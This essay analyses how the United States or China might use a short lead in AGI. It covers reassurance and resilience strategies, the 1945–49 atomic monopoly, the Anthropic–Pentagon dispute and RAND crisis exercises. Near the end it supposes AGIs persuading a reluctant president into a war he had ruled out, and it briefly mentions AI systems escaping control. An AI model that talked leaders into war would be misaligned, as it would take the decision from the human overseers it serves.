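Patell and Guest propose using several measures at once because they don't expect any one to be enough. Through regular diplomacy, Washington could give Beijing repeated evidence of its intentions and find out if its promises weren't reassuring Beijing. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. They could also build limits into chips, though the hardware may need several more years of work.

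Other measures would change how the government makes decisions. The president could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. The Pentagon could pledge to use weapons designed with AI only against an aggressor. It could also stop withholding some details of its most secret programmes from most members of the congressional committees that oversee them. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and tighten the exceptions that let presidents delay telling it about covert action.

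The wording of any new rules would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end the same day, so similar wording might not cover it. New rules could also cause alarm by suggesting that the United States already had such weapons.

These measures bind the government, but private companies build American AI. Patell and Guest note that the government already buys AI from these companies and that rivals may not see much difference between the government and the companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

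Three further ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or that stop working inside another country's borders. The border rule is easier to build, because detecting a missile's location is easier than detecting who started a war. Finally, an automatic system could shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. But a false alarm would disarm the United States needlessly, and a rival might try to cause one.

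Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they aren't sure that it should. They think reassurance would be hardest if the rival were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Reassurance might still be possible then, but it would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which the rival doubts that such an advantage is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to dominate others.

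Suppose Beijing puts the chance that such an advantage is possible at 70%, the chance that the United States gets it at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then trample China at 70%. The product is a 29% chance of disaster. To bring that below the 20% China can accept, the United States only has to lower the last figure from 70% to about 47%. If China were certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the last figure would have to fall to 20%. Diplomacy and a few reforms might achieve the smaller reduction, but probably not the larger one.

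If China led, some of these signals would be harder to send. Its legislature doesn't restrain the Communist Party's leaders, and its newspapers can't attack them for breaking a promise. But its leadership changes less often than America's, which makes its intentions somewhat more stable. China's strongest signal might be to keep publishing its models' weights, because this would give away most of its advantage at once.

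### Preparing to withstand a rival's lead

A state can also make itself less vulnerable to a rival's lead, as Frelinger and Mueller propose in their AGI Rideout strategy for RAND. They think an all-out race is dangerous if both sides expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They therefore recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many choices open as possible, whoever gets there first. It does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

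Mazarr, also at RAND, would combine restraint with resilience. He wants both countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, which is the reverse of MAIM. Resilience would mean much better cybersecurity, stronger protection for power and water supplies, and plans for running essential services after an attack. These measures would also help against terrorists and AI systems that escape control.

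Resilience eases the commitment problem because a follower that can protect itself has less need to trust anyone's promises. In the ten-period example, the follower fights because it expects only 10 a period after the leader gets AGI. If it could protect itself well enough to expect 35 a period, peace could bring it up to 415, compared with 400 from war. A leader worried about a preventive attack therefore has some reason to leave its rival's defences alone.

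Coming first is worth less if a state can withstand its rival's lead. Suppose that while only one state had AGI, its share would be 80% against a vulnerable rival but 60% against a resilient one. Over 20 years, a six-month lead would then raise the leader's average share by three quarters of a percentage point against the vulnerable rival and a quarter of a point against the resilient one. The same would apply if China led, so better American defences would also weaken the argument that the United States must win the race to protect itself.

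The strategy depends on defences keeping up with attacks. If AGI sped up research enough, a network that was safe in January might be defenceless by June. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, which would give states time to adapt. He also points out that new products still need testing and manufacturing. That point is more reasonable for weapons than for hacking, where a new tool can be ready the day an AI system writes it. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, but the cost of dispersing and protecting data centres could make that harder.

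### Whether restraint gives up the prize

Patell and Guest argue that a promise not to use the lead is meant to help the United States, even after it has spent hundreds of billions of dollars getting ahead. They reason that a preventive war with China would do the country extreme harm even if it won. They also note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

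The promise also covers only threats to another country's survival, so the United States could still grow richer, protect its networks and defend its allies. It would give up the chance to disarm China or overthrow its government, which a six-month lead probably wouldn't provide anyway. An American who wanted to win the race only to keep China from dominating would lose very little from the promise.

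Amodei's 2024 plan for an entente of democracies would lose more from restraint. The coalition would try to isolate its opponents until they were better off giving up competition with democracies, and authoritarian governments might well see that as a threat to their survival. Aschenbrenner's plan needs restraint to work, because the United States would offer its guarantee of non-interference once it was clearly winning, when China would have the least reason to believe it. The United States would have to start making that guarantee believable years earlier.

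If the United States restrained itself for too long, it might still have locked weapons and chips in foreign hands when China had AGI too and had accepted no limits. Patell and Guest point out that a rival which expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. The United States could therefore make its strictest commitments expire after a few years unless China adopted similar ones. A temporary promise would do much less to reassure a rival that expected never to catch up.

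## Whether a government would carry out any of these plans

Plans for using a lead tend to treat the United States as one person who can pick a strategy and stick to it. Gwern asks who "you" are in such a plan. The question matters because a president would have only months to choose a strategy, and Congress, the courts and probably a company could all obstruct it.

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That lead lasted about eight times as long as a half-year lead in AGI would, and Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do. The United States still didn't use the bomb to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

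### The only country with the bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. Estimates of the American stockpile between those dates differ a good deal. The table compares the figures in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*, with those in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a set of historical statistics.

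| Year | American bombs (Avey) | American bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Some of the difference may come from what counts as a bomb. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

An atomic attack would also have been slow. Until mid-1948, according to Avey, only 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry the bombs, and they needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. All the teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 would have taken almost a month. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. In 303 runs, the typical miss was about three kilometres.

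Very few people knew how weak the atomic force was. Even Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (reproduced in part in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Congress could hardly debate how to use a lead without knowing how big it was, and a secret AGI programme would create the same difficulty.

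### Calls to attack first

The most famous call for a preventive attack comes from John von Neumann, the mathematician whose work on implosion sped up the bomb's development. *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary in Life magazine (Blair, 1957), quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blair doesn't name anyone who heard the remark. Gwern treats it as a plan that could have kept the American nuclear monopoly, but Blair dates it to 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. However, Blair also reports that von Neumann had wanted to attack soon after the war, before the Soviets had nuclear weapons.

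Many others shared his view. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) mentions generals, members of Congress and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom people now remember as a pacifist.

Some officers argued privately for preventive war while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, describes a December 1947 report on the atomic tests at Bikini. The report called for the United States to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage, and to change its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with those paragraphs in brackets and told him that the decision was political. In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued in a classified memo for a largely nuclear preventive war. Truman did not change the policy.

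The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, a year after the first Soviet nuclear test and two months into the Korean War. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his job.

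### Why the monopoly went unused

One explanation is that Americans thought it wrong to strike first. Gentile calls this a powerful national ideal, and Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), Winter-Levy similarly says that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor.

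Another explanation for why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union is that the attack wouldn't have worked. American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in two to six months, and Avey notes that they didn't expect atomic bombing alone to defeat it. A military study in May 1949 estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. The United States would then have had to raise an army and retake Europe.

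Leaders may also have thought they had more time. Most experts expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build a bomb, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, both said it would take about 20. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says the Soviet test surprised even the people who had roughly predicted its date.

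Military weakness can't fully explain why Truman refused to attack. He still refused in 1950, when the United States had 369 bombs by Gartner's count and the Soviet Union had only a handful. He objected to starting a war, but he had used the bomb twice, and in 1948 he told his defense secretary that he would use it again if he had to. His objection probably prevailed so easily because the generals couldn't promise him a quick victory. Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs make the period look more settled than it was, since the war plans of the time aimed at winning a war and only incidentally at deterring one.

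### What the monopoly obtained

Avey thinks the monopoly made Stalin more careful. Stalin dropped a request to occupy part of Japan when Truman refused it. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits to the Black Sea. He blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 to prevent the creation of a West German state, but he let supply aircraft through. He lifted the blockade the following year without having stopped the new state. Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders had the bomb in mind when they made these decisions over Berlin.

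Four years of American monopoly on the atomic bomb didn't get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe or win Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. It also gave Stalin a reason to hurry. He told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us", and spent heavily on the project while much of the country was still in ruins. After the first Soviet test, he said that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have tried their bomb on the Soviet Union.

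If an AGI lead worked in the same way, China might be more cautious in a crisis for a few months while it spent far more on catching up. The American president would have less freedom than Truman in one respect, because China already has nuclear weapons, but he would also have options that Truman lacked, such as a secret attack on a training run. A president who would never bomb Beijing might approve such an attack, and Truman's refusal to start a nuclear war in 1948 is poor evidence that a later president would reject it.

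People would use AGI from the first day to write software, analyse intelligence and design weapons, whereas an atomic bomb sits in storage until somebody orders its use. A government could end up carrying out parts of a plan without ever having decided on one, so the question of who controls the system is more urgent than it was for the bomb.

### The company that owns it

In 1946 Congress made the material for atomic bombs government property, but the first American AGI would probably belong to a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and the government would be one of its customers.

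The government might not know at first that a company had built AGI. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) says that an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks some companies to let federal agencies review powerful new models 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, and a company that used its AGI only in-house would have no release to report. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, puts the annual budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at $10 million, less than some senior researchers earn at a leading laboratory.

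Once it knew, the government would have three ways of getting the system to do what it wanted:

- It could buy access. This is the quickest way, but the company can attach conditions.
- It could give orders. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to keep renewing, lets the president make companies fill government orders before others. It is much less clear that he could use it to make a company retrain a model or remove its restrictions.
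- It could seize the company. Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law allowing a seizure, but the government would have to pay compensation and would still need the engineers to cooperate.

The Pentagon tried some of this in February 2026. It wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. When Anthropic still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label. Anthropic sued, and in March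 a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

Meanwhile the armed forces kept using the model. Ferguson quotes a Financial Times report that Claude, together with Palantir's Maven system, analysed data for American operations in Iran, which began within days of Trump's order.

The dispute shows that a company can refuse the government, at least in peacetime and for a while. The government's main punishment was to stop buying from the company, which would hurt the government more than the company if nobody else had AGI. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. A company could therefore block a government plan only until an American competitor caught up, which might take weeks. Refusing would also be harder after the president had declared an emergency, and judges might be slower to intervene.

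The company might not want to refuse. In May 2026 Anthropic called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and recommended policies "to lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028. An executive who agrees with the government about the race may still disagree about bombing data centres or sharing the technology afterwards, and Gwern's "you" would have to include both the executive and the government.

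### What officials mean by winning

A government is more likely to carry out a plan if it knows what it wants, and American officials have been vague about their goals. The legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026 refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a little more specific. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry and user base will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. Unlike a second country landing on the Moon, though, a second country with AGI might threaten the first.

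Other officials concentrate on what losing would mean. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." Ferguson reports that the "ultimate threat" Bessent had in mind was somebody using AI to create a disease ten times worse than Covid. Getting AGI before China wouldn't prevent that, since a terrorist could use a stolen or freely available model. The Pentagon can at least work towards Hegseth's aim of an "AI-first warfighting force", but that aim covers how the armed forces will operate and leaves open what they should do to China during a window of superiority.

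Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) describes a conference where experts criticised the "AGI race" as ill-defined.

It seems likely that the US government has a policy for getting ahead in AI and expects to work out later what to do with a lead. Vague public aims aren't necessarily a fault, since a president gains nothing by announcing a plan to cripple China's AI industry, and officials may have secret plans. But such a plan would need money, intelligence and practice years in advance, and few signs of that preparation have appeared in public. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes was still urging the government to start rehearsing an intervention.

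### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has tried to find out how officials might behave by having people play their roles. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants spend two hours discussing a crisis with someone playing the national security adviser, and then recommend a course of action to the president. Participants have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions on nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, which works out to about 13 people per session.

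RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first half, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

The participants first had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to have people who could check. They often recommended investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies go faster. Some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

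Participants disagreed about how far to go. Predd and colleagues found that those who believed in a first-mover advantage considered more seriously measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. Others put safety first and were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

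The participants' definition of AGI also mattered, because it determined how much time they thought they had. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage and what long-term benefits would come from using it. In the exercise, they raised this question, which is close to Gwern's, after the American company had announced its AGI, when part of the window had already passed.

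Six sessions are a small sample, and two hours of discussion can't reproduce months of pressure from generals, markets and voters. The scenario also begins with a Chinese crash programme, which probably made participants more competitive than if the United States had moved first. The result about first-mover advantage is still believable, since it matches what theories of preventive war predict. It also means that the people most likely to order a drastic plan are those most confident that a lead will last, and they will have taken large risks for little gain if it turns out to be short.

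Real officials seem just as unsure. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security. None felt able to predict how AI would change relations between states, and none knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, suggested that the armed forces can take in little of the AI available to them, and thought their ability to absorb it would matter more than the technology itself.

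### What Beijing wants from AI

Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, and China's spending fits its aim of spreading AI through the economy. AI for robots and other machines is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture capital fund. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

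Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want AGI. In his CNAS paper, Stokes compared several interpretations of Beijing's policy and concluded that the truth is a messy, changing mixture of them.

Part of the explanation may be that China lacks the resources for the other strategy. Chan notes that Chinese laboratories work on cheaper, more efficient models largely because they lack chips and capital. If AGI suddenly looked achievable, or the Americans demonstrated it, Beijing could change its mind. It did something similar with semiconductors after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, greatly stepping up what Chan calls a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own. This is some of the best evidence for Gwern's prediction that an American victory would set off a Chinese crash programme.

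If China got AGI first, it would be clearer who decides how to use it. The system would probably still come from a company, but no Chinese company could resist the government for long. A 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services, and in 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. Xi Jinping could put an AGI to work for the state without facing a lawsuit. There would also be fewer people around him who could talk him out of a bad plan.

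Beijing already wants AI to make its factories more productive, improve its robots and strengthen its armed forces, and it would probably use a lead for these purposes first. Its security services would want AGI for surveillance and hacking. None of this requires a new strategy, and most of it would continue after the Americans caught up. An attempt to disarm the United States would be far outside anything China has prepared for.

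Taiwan is the most worrying exception. Ferguson suggests that a China that felt threatened by an American lead might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to respond, aiming to gain control of the island's chip industry without an invasion. A China that held the lead might be tempted too, because it would have AGI but too few chips to run it on. But half a year of AGI wouldn't give it many new ships or trained crews, so its advantage would lie mainly in hacking, planning and propaganda.

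### Asking the AGIs

In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company had no idea how it would make money, but planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it. A government could likewise ask such a system what to do with a lead. Gwern objected that this wouldn't help if the only plans that would work are ones the leading government won't carry out.

AGIs might find a plan nobody has proposed, or remove the objection to an existing one. The United States might reject a treaty because it couldn't verify Chinese compliance, then sign one if its AGIs invented a reliable way to detect hidden training runs. Cheaper defences could make a rival's AGI easier to tolerate. In these cases the government already wants the result and lacks only a method, which millions of AGIs working as researchers might well find.

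They would be much less help with an attack. Suppose a president will order a strike only if he thinks it has at least a 95% chance of working. The AGIs tell him the chance is 99%. He is 80% sure that he can trust their estimate, and if he can't, he thinks the chance is about even. For him, the chance of success is:

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 89%

He rejects the plan. Even if the AGIs improved it until they were certain it would succeed, his confidence in it would rise only to 90%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to earn more of his trust through a long record of being right about similar things, and nobody has such a record on disarming China.

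In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. He might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be certain enough to attack.

AGIs could perhaps persuade a reluctant president, since a system that is better than people at most things may also be better at argument. But a government that let its AGIs talk it into a war it had ruled out would have let them make the decision. Officials who already worried about losing control of AI would have good reason to object. The company that built the AGIs might object too, and could train them not to attempt such persuasion.

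Events unrelated to AI can also change political will. In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the countries at war not to bomb civilians. In March 1945, after more than five years of world war, American aircraft burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people. An American president who would not bomb Chinese data centres in January might do so in June if China had attacked Taiwan in the meantime. But that war would have started for other reasons, and winning the race to AGI would be only one of the president's aims.
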